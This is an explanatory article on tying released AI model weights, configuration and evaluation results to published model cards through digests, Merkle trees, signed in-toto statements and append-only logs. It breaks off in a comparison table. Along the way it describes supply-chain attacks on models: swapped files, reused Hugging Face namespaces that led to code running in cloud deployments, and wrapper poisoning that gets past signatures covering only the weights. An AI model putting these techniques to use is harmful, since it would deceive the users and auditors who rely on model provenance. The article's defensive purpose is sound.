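# Digests, signatures and transparency logs for tying AI model weights and evaluations to published disclosures

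## How a disclosure can come apart from the model it describes

A disclosure here means any published document that makes claims about an AI model. Companies publish model cards, system cards and evaluation reports, which describe what a model is, how the company trained it and how it scored on tests. The model itself consists mostly of very large files holding its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An ordinary disclosure contains nothing that ties it to those files. It gives the model's name, and readers assume that the system the company tested and the files on the download page are both the model with that name.

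Software distributors have tools for checking that kind of assumption. Cryptographic digests identify exact files, digital signatures tie a statement to whoever made it, and append-only public logs preserve what people have signed. All three can be applied to AI models, with some difficulty.

In an invented example, a developer releases a model with 70 billion parameters (individual weights). Each parameter takes 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so the weights total 140 GB. The developer splits them into 30 files of about 4.7 GB each and puts them on a public download site with a model card that includes the sentence "this model scored 81% on test T".

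### How the sentence can be false

The 81% may be an honest measurement and still be false of the files a reader downloads.

Training produces several saved versions of a model, called checkpoints or snapshots, and a developer can test one and release another. Probably the best-known case is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025. Meta's announcement gave a score of 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote between competing answers, and disclosed in half a sentence that the score belonged to "an experimental chat version". The programmer Simon Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, first took the model in second place on the leaderboard for the released one and later added a correction. LMArena complained, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder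 (2025) reported that the votes LMArena published showed longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When LMArena ranked the downloadable version, it placed below GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025); one user found it in 32nd place.

Smaller gaps of this kind are common. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) attributes all its results to a "near-final release checkpoint", and readers cannot tell how much that checkpoint differed from the released model. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the results come from the final deployed checkpoint unless otherwise stated, but the outside evaluators who tested the refusal policy had an early snapshot. Sometimes there is a good reason to test an earlier version. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic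 explains that refusals would have lowered several scores on chemical and biological risk, so those scores come from an earlier snapshot without the harmlessness safeguards. But two pages earlier, the card flatly states that all the evaluations "in this section" ran on the final snapshot, and readers must guess which evaluations "this section" includes. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for better reporting, would have developers state explicitly whether their results came from versions other than the released one. That would help, though outsiders would still have no way to check the written answer.

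Someone can also replace a file and keep its name. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) lists the supply-chain risks of openly available models, including an attacker swapping a model for something malicious, and notes that real attacks have already exploited some of these risks. A careless update can look much the same to outsiders. *BadNets* (2017), a paper on hidden backdoors in neural networks, describes a web page that offered a pretrained model with a digest of the file. The page's history showed that its author had updated the digest once, but neither digest matched the file available at the time. *BadNets* speculates that the author changed the model and forgot to update the digest.

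What a model name refers to can also change. Hosted services often provide an alias, a stable name that the provider redirects to newer models. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traces one alias, deepseek-chat, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Download sites have a milder form of the problem, because a repository keeps its name when its contents are revised. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, had records of the names of three public checkpoints but not the exact revision of every one, so it does not claim from the names alone that the bytes were identical.

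Many people run a quantized copy of a model instead of the released files. The copy's weights have been converted to fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine; at 4 bits, the 140 GB in the example shrink to about 35 GB plus some overhead. The copy is a different file, usually from a third party, and the 81% was measured on the original. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such copies and found none with a record complete enough for an outsider to rebuild the copy from its source and compare the two. They rebuilt several files after working out the missing settings themselves.

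A disclosure can also stop matching the model when the weights stay the same but the test changes. A score depends on prompts, settings and grading code as well as on the questions. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, then revised the model's results on HealthBench, a health benchmark, on September 22 because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The card also warns that scores from previous cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, since graders, datasets and evaluations change over time.

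### Digests and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function turns a string of bytes of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits, written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same input always gives the same digest, and flipping a single bit anywhere in a 4.7 GB file changes about half the bits of the digest.

There are more possible files than digests, so some files must share a digest. Security depends on nobody being able to find such files. An intruder who wants to substitute a malicious file for one whose digest the developer has already published must match that exact digest, which takes around 2²⁵⁶ attempts for an ideal 256-bit function. A dishonest developer has an easier search because it can prepare both models in advance, a good one to test and a worse one to release, and can use any pair that shares a digest. This takes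 only about 2¹²⁸ attempts, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of files tried. A hash function is collision-resistant if this easier search is also infeasible. SHA-1, the function behind the stale digest in the *BadNets* story, lost that property in 2017, when researchers published two different PDF files with the same digest.

If the model card gives the digests of the released files, a reader can hash the download and compare. The digests will not match if a file has been replaced or if its name now points to a different file. A converted copy will not match either, but that mismatch is nearly useless because faithful and sabotaged conversions both produce it. The comparison cannot reveal that the developer tested an earlier checkpoint unless whoever ran the test also recorded the digest of the weights they loaded. Similarly, a reader can check whether the test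 code has changed only if its digest was recorded on the day of the test.

Thirty files mean thirty digests. A manifest lists every file with its digest, and hashing the manifest in a fixed form gives one root digest that names the whole release. A Merkle tree also ends in a single digest, but builds up to it in layers. With four files $f_1$ to $f_4$, a hash function $H$, and $\|$ for joining strings end to end:

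$$h_i = H(\texttt{0x00} \,\|\, f_i) \quad \text{for } i = 1, 2, 3, 4$$

$$h_{12} = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_3 \,\|\, h_4)$$

$$\text{root} = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34})$$

Changing any file changes the root. To check $f_3$ alone, a reader who trusts the root needs only $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The reader hashes $f_3$, combines the result with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, combines $h_{12}$ with that, and compares the final digest with the root. The number of extra digests grows with the logarithm of the number of leaves. It is two for four leaves, at most five for 30 and about twenty for a million. The leading bytes distinguish leaves from branches. Without them, somebody could present a tree of two "files", the strings $h_1 \| h_2$ and $h_3 \| h_4$, and get the same root.

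A plain list of digests is good enough for 30 files, since 30 digests of 32 bytes take up 960 bytes. Hash trees are worth using when one very large file has many pieces, or when a log has millions of entries.

### Signatures, statements and logs

Someone who can replace a file can often also replace a digest published next to its download link. Digital signatures address this problem. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature from a message (in practice, usually from the message's digest), and anyone with the public key can check it. Producing a signature that passes the check is infeasible without the private key.

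A signature prevents an intruder on the download site from swapping the files unnoticed, provided that the reader checks it and got the public key from somewhere the intruder does not control. It does not protect against a stolen key, or against a developer who swaps the files and signs again. Old signatures also stay valid, so someone can serve last year's release under this year's name and it will still pass the check. Liu and Tsai point out that a signature on a quantized copy proves who published the copy, but not that it is faithful to the original.

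A signature on bare weight files also leaves open what the signer meant by it. in-toto, an open framework for recording how people produce software, has a standard format for spelling that out, the statement. For the example release it could look like this, with shortened digests:

```json
{
  "subject": [
    {
      "name": "example-70b",
      "digest": { "sha256": "9f2c...e41a" }
    }
  ],
  "predicateType": "urn:example:test-result:v1",
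  "predicate": {
    "test": "T",
    "testCodeDigest": { "sha256": "51d0...7bb3" },
    "score": 0.81
  }
}
```

The subject is the thing the statement is about, here the root digest of the weights. The predicate type identifies the kind of claim so that software can parse the rest, and the predicate holds the claim itself. A complete statement also has a `_type` field that gives the format version. Once somebody signs the statement, it becomes an attestation.

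Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, software matches subjects purely by digest, and the name is optional. Renaming the model therefore doesn't affect the match, and giving the old name to new weights doesn't attach the 81% to them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) also recommends binding signed claims to digests, because file names and tags are ambiguous and an attacker can put a different artifact behind them. But a statement may list digests from several hash functions, and one match is enough. If a reader's software still accepts SHA-1, the match is only as secure as SHA-1, whatever other digests the statement lists.

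A reader can use this statement to detect an evaluation that used an earlier checkpoint or altered test code, because the recorded digests will differ from those of the released weights and the published test. But this check works only if the evaluator recorded the correct digests, since an evaluator who tests one checkpoint and enters the digest of another still produces a valid attestation.

An append-only log addresses a different risk, that a developer might sign one statement for the public and another for a regulator, or quietly sign a replacement. The log is a public list whose entries are never removed or edited, and its operator builds a Merkle tree over them so that outsiders can detect cheating. If readers accept only statements that appear in the log, anyone can find a second signature over a second set of weights. The log does not stop the developer from signing a second statement,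 and it does not check whether the reported scores are true.

### Claims and claimants

*Signing ML Artifacts*, a 2025 paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, divides signed claims about models into three kinds. In an integrity claim, identity A attests that model X has a certain digest. In a provenance claim, A attests that X came out of process P with inputs I. A generic property claim has the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A", and the paper gives a benchmark score as an example. The 81% score is a property claim, and it depends on an integrity claim because the score doesn't describe a definite model until X is tied to particular bytes.

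The three kinds of claim differ in who can check them. Anyone with the files can test an integrity claim. A provenance claim concerns events inside the developer's data center, which outsiders did not see. Property claims fall between the two, and how easily outsiders can check them depends on the property.

All three end in "as attested by identity A", a phrase from what the paper calls the claimant model. A reader first decides whether to trust A, then checks the signature. If the claim proves false, the reader trusts A less in future. The signature establishes that A is responsible for the claim and prevents A from later denying having made it, but it does not show that the claim is true. The paper states explicitly that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

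It has much less on who would discover the falsehood. The fuller version in Trillian's *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for an open-source program that runs public logs, assigns that job to a verifier. A claimant makes a claim, which must be falsifiable, and a believer relies on it to do something they would not do if it were false. The verifier can check the claim, and an arbiter acts on false ones. Logs are used because the believer and the verifier are usually different parties, and the verifier needs a way to find every claim that somebody has believed.

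Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* gives the example of an invented phone maker that signs and logs a record of every software update. A thief with the maker's key can sign and log a malicious update just as easily. The log helps only if the maker's security team reads every entry, knows which updates the maker released, and changes the keys when it finds an entry it doesn't recognize.

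The reported 81% also combines several claims, which different people can check. Anyone who downloads the 140 GB of weights can confirm the digest. If the developer has published test T, anyone with enough hardware can rerun it, though a result of 80.4% is weak evidence against the claim unless the card also specified the settings and the expected variation. If T is private, only the people who hold it can check the score in practice. Without special hardware, only the people who ran the original test know whether they used these weights.

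### Downloads and hosted services

All of this assumes that the reader has the files. Many of the most capable models are available only as a service, where people send text to the company's servers and get text back, so users have no weights to hash. Each answer comes with a model name, but the provider supplies that name itself. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine companies that serve their own models this way and found none that let an outsider confirm that the model answering is the one in the published evaluation.

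Even a digest of the weights would not fully identify such a service. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, so they would share a digest yet respond differently to some requests. Publishing the digest could still be worthwhile because it commits the company to a particular set of weights, which an auditor with access to the servers could check later.

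## Deciding what the disclosure must identify

Before anyone hashes or signs anything, the developer has to decide what counts as the model. The weight files are the obvious part, but other software has to load them, turn a user's text into numbers, run the calculation and turn the result back into text. Each step has its own files and settings, and changing one of them can change the 81% even if the weights stay the same.

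### The inventory

The disclosure must first identify the weight files, and the manifest has to list every one. If it omits one of 30 files, about 2.3 billion parameters can change without changing any digest in the manifest.

Configuration files specify how the software should assemble the weights into a network, such as how many layers it has, how it keeps track of word order, and which output marks the end of an answer. Many wrong values stop the model from loading, but others are harder to notice. For example, a wrong word-order setting can leave short answers intact but make the model worse at handling long documents. The configuration often also sets a default temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word, and a different default can shift a test score.

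The tokenizer cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number, and the model's weights are trained with one particular numbering. If somebody swaps the numbers for "yes" and "no", the model will process every "yes" as "no" and output "yes" when the weights favor "no".

A chat template is a short piece of code that formats a conversation as a single string, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. A model given the wrong template usually still answers, but often less well. A template can also add an instruction to every conversation without the user seeing it.

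Adapters are small sets of extra weights that the software adds to the main ones at loading time, usually to specialize a model with little compute. The digests of all 30 weight files match whether or not an adapter is loaded. If the tests used no adapter, the disclosure should therefore state this, because readers can't tell from an omission whether one was loaded.

Inference code is the software that runs the network. Some repositories include their own, which the user's machine runs when it loads the model. Even without any intent to deceive, two programs can round the same arithmetic differently, so one occasionally picks a different word, and the rest of the answer depends on that word. Inference code can also rewrite an answer after the model has finished it.

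The system prompt is text that whoever runs the model places before the user's first message. If the developer measured the 81% with a system prompt telling the model to check its work, a reader who runs the test without that prompt may get a lower score.

The last two items are the evaluation package and a dated version of the disclosure itself. Without the package, "test T" could mean any of several tests. The date matters because a developer may revise the results, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores.

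These parts need more than one digest because they change at different times. The weights, configuration, tokenizer, template and any bundled code belong in the release manifest, since users download them together. Adapters, the system prompt and the inference software version can differ between test runs, so they belong in each run's record, next to the evaluation package. The card needs a separate digest.

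### Signing only the weights

If developers sign only the weights, the signature does not cover the rest of the application. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) studied this gap in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*. They left the models unchanged and altered the wrapper (the code and templates that prepare the prompt and process the answer) and its configuration file. The changes were deliberately harmless, such as adding a banner or a disclaimer to the answers.

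They ran the altered files with fifteen language and vision-language models, some downloaded and some reached through a provider's programming interface (API). On the five models they studied most closely, the change reached the user 91 to 100% of the time. When a signature covered the weights and software packages but not the wrapper and its configuration, the change still reached the user 75 to 82% of the time. This drop is odd, since the signature did not cover the altered files. They attribute values below 100% to how outputs were formatted, parsed and filtered.

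The number of models adds less evidence than it seems to, because the wrapper acted after the model had finished its answer, so the choice of model hardly mattered. The accuracy results are more useful. Accuracy moved by less than a percentage point on five of the six tests with short, definite answers and rose by 1.7 points on the sixth. Only a comparison of image captions showed a clear drop, because the added text counted as part of the caption. A reader who reran test T on a release altered in this way would probably get about 81% again and conclude that nothing was wrong.

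A signature over the whole bundle, including the wrapper and configuration, blocks the attack "by construction", as Arif and colleagues put it. This claim is based on how signatures work, not on a measurement, but it is safe as long as an honest party signed a clean bundle.

### Names, branches and tags

A model's owner can easily make its name refer to different files. Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, keeps each model in a repository run by Git, a version-control system, at an address of the form Author/ModelName. Unless the user asks for a particular version, the software downloads the one that the repository's main branch currently points to. A branch is a label that moves forward every time the owner saves a change. A tag, such as "v1.0", is supposed to stay on one version, but the owner can delete it and attach the same tag to another.

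The author's name can also pass to someone else. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that anybody can register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. The new owner can then create a model with the old model's name, and every program that downloads the model by name will fetch the new files.

If the original owner deletes a Hugging Face account, downloads of its models fail until somebody registers the name again, and those failures may alert users. Users get no such warning if a company first transfers its models to a new account, for example after a takeover, and then deletes the old one, because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new address. Once a stranger registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same requests return the stranger's files.

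Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face in their catalogs. Both catalogs included models whose author accounts no longer existed. For each service, they registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their server. When they deployed the model through the cloud service, they gained access to the environment running it. They removed the code afterwards. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names open to registration. Google, which heard about the problem in February 2025, now scans daily for models whose author accounts have disappeared and blocks their deployment, but this protects only people who use Google's catalog.

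The aliases of hosted services, such as deepseek-chat, have the same weakness by design.

### What a commit hash covers

As a remedy, Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning a commit, which is a saved state of a repository that Git names by a hash. A program that requests a particular commit gets that version or an error. Someone who takes over an abandoned name can't supply different files under the old commit's hash, so the download fails with a visible error.

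Whether the commit hash also identifies the weights depends on how the repository stores them. Git computes the hash from the commit's author, date and message, the previous commit's hash, and the hash of a listing of the files. The listing contains each file's name and hash. But Git handles files of several gigabytes poorly, so model repositories usually store them elsewhere and replace each with a pointer. The pointer is a three-line text file containing the version of the pointer format, the SHA-256 digest of the real file and its size in bytes.

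In the example release, the commit hash directly covers 30 pointers of a little over 100 bytes each, and none of the 140 GB of weights. It still covers the weights indirectly, because each pointer contains a digest of its file, but someone has to check that the file matches. Software can identify the weights by hashing each downloaded file and comparing the result with the digest in its pointer. If it compares only the size, it will accept any file of the right length.

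Further up the chain, Git's own hashes are weaker because Git still uses SHA-1 by default, although current versions reject files that show traces of the known collision attack. A developer who wanted two versions of a small configuration file under one commit hash would have to get around that check. Doing so is much harder than moving a tag, but SHA-256 would offer stronger protection.

A commit hash also covers too much, since it includes the date, the message and the history. If someone uploads the same 30 files to a second site, the new repository will have a different commit hash. A file digest stays the same wherever the file goes, but doesn't show where to find it. A good disclosure therefore gives the repository and commit, so that readers can fetch the files, and the root digest, so that they can check them.

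### A card inside the release it describes

On Hugging Face, the model card is a file in the repository. If the manifest covers every file in the release, including the card, the card cannot state the root digest, because adding the digest to the card would change the manifest and therefore the digest.

Let $F(r)$ be the root digest that results when the developer writes the value $r$ into the card and hashes the whole release. The card is correct only if

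$$F(r) = r$$

Such an $r$ may well exist. If the hash function behaves like a random function on $N = 2^{256}$ possible digests, the chance that no value satisfies the equation is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{N} \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 37\%$$

which leaves a 63% chance that at least one does. Finding it is another matter. Each guess succeeds with probability $2^{-256}$, and rewording the card to try again doesn't improve the odds. The same applies to Git: no card can state the hash of the commit that contains it, although it can state the hash of an earlier one.

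The simplest solution is to leave the card out of the manifest. The developer hashes everything else, gets a root digest and writes it into the card. This works, but it leaves the card unprotected. Somebody can change a figure in it from 81% to 91%, and every digest will still match. The exclusion also has to name one exact file, because a looser rule, such as ignoring all text files, could exempt the chat template too.

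Alternatively, the developer can issue a detached statement, a separate signed file that gives the digests of the release and the card. The release and the card don't have to mention each other, and a change to either becomes visible. But people copy cards, quote them and share them as PDFs, and a reader who has only the card won't know which files it describes or that a statement exists.

Doing both costs almost nothing. The developer first finishes the model files and computes their root digest, then writes that digest into the card, hashes the finished card, and signs a statement naming both. Each digest covers only material that was complete before it, so there is no loop. In the in-toto format the statement might look like this, with shortened digests and an invented predicate type:

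```json
{
  "subject": [
    {
      "name": "example-70b",
      "digest": { "sha256": "7d41...b8c6" }
    }
  ],
  "predicateType": "urn:example:disclosure:v1",
  "predicate": {
    "document": "example-70b model card",
    "version": "1.1",
    "date": "2026-12-01",
    "status": "current",
    "documentDigest": { "sha256": "c07e...19d2" },
    "replaces": { "sha256": "3ab8...f560" }
  }
}
```

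The statement's subject is the release without its card, and its predicate identifies the card. The manifest must not include the statement, because that would bring back the circular dependency.

### Correcting or withdrawing a card

Keeping the card outside the root digest lets a developer correct a mistake in the card without appearing to have changed the model. Suppose the 81% turns out to be 78% because of a fault in the scoring code. The developer publishes version 1.1 of the card and signs a new statement that has the same subject, includes the new card's digest and lists the old card's digest under `replaces`. The unchanged subject shows that the weights are the same. The commit hash changes with every edit to the card, so a reader who compares only commits can't tell a corrected typo from a new model.

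The old version should stay available because people have already quoted it, and anyone trying to work out why two articles give different scores for one model needs both texts. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it promise to keep earlier versions of their model documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market and to protect the documentation from unintended changes. Its standard form has fields for a version number and the date of the last update. A digest of each version would let an inspector confirm that the archived text matches the company's original.

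A developer that withdraws a card should also issue a new statement. If it only deletes the card, every copy in circulation still matches the old signed statement and looks valid. The new statement should give the withdrawn card's digest, set the status to "withdrawn" and specify whether the problem is in one result, the whole document or the model. It only helps readers who find it, which is one reason to put such statements in a public log.

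### Model cards and bills of materials

A model card is an awkward place for a long list of digests. People write model cards for other people, in whatever layout they like, so software can't reliably find a digest in one. A bill of materials, by contrast, is a machine-readable list of a piece of software's components. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, were first used for ordinary software and now have fields for AI models.

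CycloneDX treats a model as a component, which can have digests. It also supports model-card information, including performance figures, so one record can contain both the 81% figure and the digest of the weights. If the developer prefers a separate card, the record can link to it and include its digest. SPDX is better at recording relationships. It can describe models and datasets as separate packages, each with digests, and link a model to the datasets used to train or test it. This is an advantage for the inventory here, which includes adapters and test data.

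Both formats make the digests optional, so a bill of materials with a name, a version and no digest can be valid, even though it identifies the model no better than a web page does. It makes sense to state the root digest in the card, where people will see it, and to keep the full list of digests in a manifest or bill of materials for software to read.

*From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) describes plans to connect these records. The plans build on the model-signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, which would extend its single manifest from models to datasets and other associated files. Linking the manifest with model cards and bills of materials would let a company find out which of its models were trained on a dataset that later proved to be poisoned. For this to work, every record must identify the dataset in the same way, and a digest does this much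 more reliably than a name.

System cards still tend to identify the tested model in words, as xAI and Anthropic do when they refer to a final checkpoint or snapshot. These phrases help readers, but an auditor couldn't use them to pick out the tested model from several saved versions on a company's servers. Developers who release weights through Git already have a SHA-256 digest in the pointer for each large file, so they would only have to copy those digests, or a root digest, into the card.

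### What the law requires

The EU code comes closest to requiring a digest. The European Commission's form has an entry for the model's name, which should be a "unique identifier", but its example is "Llama 3.1-405B", an ordinary product name. A separate entry on model authenticity is for evidence of the model's provenance, such as "a secure hash if binaries are distributed", but only "where available".

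The public wouldn't necessarily see this entry, which is meant for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, who receive it on request, and not for companies that build products on the model. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing what they document. For a hosted service, the suggested evidence is its web address, which doesn't identify the model running there. The documentation commitments also exempt free and open-source models that meet the AI Act's conditions, unless they pose systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The commitments therefore don't cover many of the models whose files an outsider could hash.

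According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, companies with systemic-risk models also commit to describing in a report how they intend the model to operate. An inspector can compare the model's behavior with that specification, but still has to know which model to inspect.

The US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the largest AI models, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as sharing one core template. California's law, the first of the three, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The report must give the developer's website and contact details, and the model's release date, languages, output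 types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

The list doesn't include a digest, a version number or even the model's name, though a company would probably include the name anyway. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have the same list. All three laws require a new report for a "substantially modified" version of a model, and large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. They can release a version with smaller changes under the old report.

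New York and Illinois also make large developers file a disclosure statement with the state. It must list the company's business names, its offices in the state, its contacts and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more, but it need not list the company's models.

The laws deal with the integrity of weights, but for security purposes. A large developer's framework must cover how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer. In *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, Nee reads the Illinois provisions as safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorized access. A company that takes weight security seriously will probably keep digests of its weights, because comparing them is the easiest way to notice a modification, but nothing obliges it to publish the digests.

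Illinois goes further than the other two in ways that could help. Developers must provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", and a digest would fit easily into such a file. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year, with access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Illinois does not require auditors to check that the assessed weights are the deployed ones, but an auditor could ask for both digests and compare them.

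All three laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company assessed one checkpoint and deployed a riskier one, a prosecutor might argue that its report was misleading, but would first have to establish which checkpoint the report described. New York may be able to make that easier without a new law, by requiring companies to publish a digest. The New York State Senate authorized the office that will administer the act to consider additional publication requirements where they would promote safety and transparency, and a digest rule could fall within that power.

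## Computing digests for very large weight files

Once the list of files is settled, the developer has to reduce 140 GB to one short digest. The steps are simple, but two people get the same digest only if they agree on every detail.

### From 34 files to one digest

Suppose the example release contains 30 weight files and four small ones: the configuration, the tokenizer, the chat template and an index that shows which weight file holds which part of the network. The developer runs SHA-256 over each of the 34 files and sorts the results by path. Computers list the contents of a folder in different orders, so the sorting rule has to settle such matters as whether capital letters come first. The developer then writes the manifest in a fixed form, here with shortened digests:

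```
chat_template.jinja                e83b...04c9
config.json                        15fa...d270
model-00001-of-00030.safetensors   b6c4...91ee
...
model-00030-of-00030.safetensors   2f07...a85d
model.safetensors.index.json       90d1...3c6b
tokenizer.json                     c4a2...f718
```

Running SHA-256 over the manifest gives the root digest, say 7d41...b8c6. One extra space in the manifest would change the root digest, so the fixed form must also cover spaces and line endings. The manifest is only a few kilobytes long, so hashing the weight files takes nearly all the computation.

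Sigstore's *model_signing*, a free library from an open-source project for signing software, automates these steps. Maruseac, in *Add in-toto format as hash of shard hashes*, gave an early version of it a slightly different last step. The software joins the sorted digests $d_1$ to $d_n$ end to end, without the file names, and hashes the result:

$$R = \text{SHA-256}(d_1 \,\|\, d_2 \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, d_n)$$

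For 34 files, the input to this last hash is 1,088 bytes. The file names go into another part of the signed statement, so the signature covers them but the root digest does not. The test data accompanying the change include two one-file models with the same contents but different file names, and both have the same root digest.

This matters if a model card quotes only the root. Renaming `chat_template.jinja` to `chat_template.bak` would leave the sorting order and the root unchanged, but software that can't find the template may fall back on a different one. If the root were computed over the whole manifest, including file names, the renaming would change it.

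García Veytia (2025) proposed a `digest` command for the library that prints the root without signing anything. One user in the discussion wanted this so they could use the root as the subject for other attestations. The printed root depends on which files are excluded. By default the library skips Git's own files, and users can exclude others. The example in Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* excludes `README.md`, which on Hugging Face is the model card. Excluding the card allows it to state the root digest, but anyone who hashes the same folder with the card included will get a different root and may suspect tampering. The card should therefore list the excluded files next to the root.

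### Same weights, different digests

If one byte changes in the seventeenth weight file, that file's digest and the root both change, but the other 33 digests stay the same. A reader who has the manifest can therefore identify which file to download again, whereas the root alone shows only that something differs.

The digests can also change even if the weights stay the same. If the developer repacks the 30 weight files as 15 larger ones, the result is 15 new digests, a new index and a new root. Saving the model again as 30 files can also change the digests. A file in the common safetensors format starts with a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each tensor (a block of weights, such as the matrix for one layer). If a newer version of the software adds a note to every header, all 30 digests change.

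| Change to the release | Weight-file digests | Root digest |
|---|---|---|
| One byte in one weight file | One changes | Changes |
| Chat template renamed, sorting order unchanged | None change | Changes only if the rule includes names |
| Same weights repacked into 15 files | All change | Changes |
| Same weights saved with new headers | All change | Changes |
| Same files uploaded to another site | None change | Stays the same |

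A digest computed over tensors would avoid most of these false alarms. The software would hash each tensor's name, number type, shape and raw values, sort the results by name and hash the list, so file boundaries and header notes would not affect the digest. Sigstore mentions hashing tensors as a possible future feature, but version 1.1.1 of the library handles only files and pieces of files. Until that changes, a developer who repacks a release has to publish a new manifest and a signed statement that the old and new roots represent the same weights. Tensor digests would not help with quantized copies, because quantization changes the tensors.

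### Why SHA-256 is sequential

SHA-256 pads the file and cuts it into blocks $m_1$ to $m_N$ of 64 bytes. It starts from a fixed 256-bit value $s_0$ and mixes in one block at a time with a compression function $c$:

$$s_j = c(s_{j-1},\, m_j) \quad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, N, \qquad \text{digest} = s_N$$

Computing the digest of a 4.7 GB weight file takes about 73 million steps. Each step depends on the result of the one before it, so a second processor core can't start in the middle.

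The same design lets software hash a file of any size as the bytes arrive, without holding the file in memory, because it has to keep only the current 32-byte value and a little bookkeeping data between steps. But the bytes must arrive in order, and download software often fetches several parts of a large file at once.

### Four ways to hash in parallel

The simplest remedy is to hash several files at the same time. With 30 weight files, this can use up to 30 cores without changing the digests. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that separate file digests also let users check only the files they need when a repository offers one model in several formats. Hashing by file doesn't help when a release is one enormous file.

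Software can also cut each file into chunks and list a digest for every chunk. Sigstore's library uses 1 GB chunks, which it calls shards, by default. Each 4.7 GB file then has four full chunks and a shorter one, for a total of 150 across the weights. The default used to be about 1 MB, which would require about 140,000 manifest entries for the same weights. Schrock (2025), in *change default shard size to 1GB*, reported that the larger chunks made hashing 5 to 87% faster, depending on the model, and cut the size of the manifest by 99.9%. Most of the speed gain came from increasing the chunk size to about 50 MB, so going up to 1 GB mainly shrinks the manifest.

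Chunk digests can't be combined into the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the file, such as the one in a Git pointer. Changing the chunk size also changes the root, so Maruseac's format records the chunk size beside each digest. Hugging Face's *Xet documentation* describes a format called a "Merkle Database", which tracks files in pieces to help the site avoid storing the same data twice.

Merkle trees allow much smaller pieces without a huge manifest, because the developer publishes only the root. With 8,192-byte blocks, the tree for the 140 GB of weights has about 17 million leaves, which thousands of processor threads can hash at once. A reader can check one block with about 25 extra digests, so download software could reject a bad block immediately instead of finding the error after 4.7 GB. If one block changes, the developer recomputes only the 25 or so digests between it and the root, provided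 someone has kept the rest of the tree, which takes about 1.1 GB here.

BLAKE3, a newer hash function, has a built-in tree structure. Its digest is the same however many cores compute it, so Sigstore's library turns off its own chunking when a user selects BLAKE3. But BLAKE3 digests don't match the SHA-256 digests already in Git pointers.

Lattice hashing replaces the tree with addition. The software hashes each block $M_i$ together with its position $i$, treats the result as a row of $n$ numbers of $d$ bits each, and adds up the rows column by column, discarding anything that overflows:

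$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{k} h(i \,\|\, M_i) \bmod 2^d$$

Adding the block hashes gives the same sum in any order, so the cores can finish in any order. Each hash must include its block's position, because otherwise someone could rearrange the blocks without changing the sum.

Updates are very cheap. To replace block $j$, the software subtracts the old row and adds the new one:

$$D' = D - h(j \,\|\, M_j) + h(j \,\|\, M'_j) \bmod 2^d$$

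In a toy version with two columns and 4-bit numbers, three blocks might hash to (9, 3), (12, 14) and (5, 6). The columns add up to (26, 23), or (10, 7) modulo 16. If the second block changes and now hashes to (1, 8), the update subtracts the old hash and adds the new one, giving (10 − 12 + 1, 7 − 14 + 8), or (15, 1) modulo 16. This update takes the same amount of work whether there are three blocks or 17 million. Adding up all three current hashes from scratch also gives (15, 1).

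| Method | Pieces in the 140 GB | Work after one byte changes | Checking one piece alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 30 | Hash 4.7 GB | Possible with the manifest |
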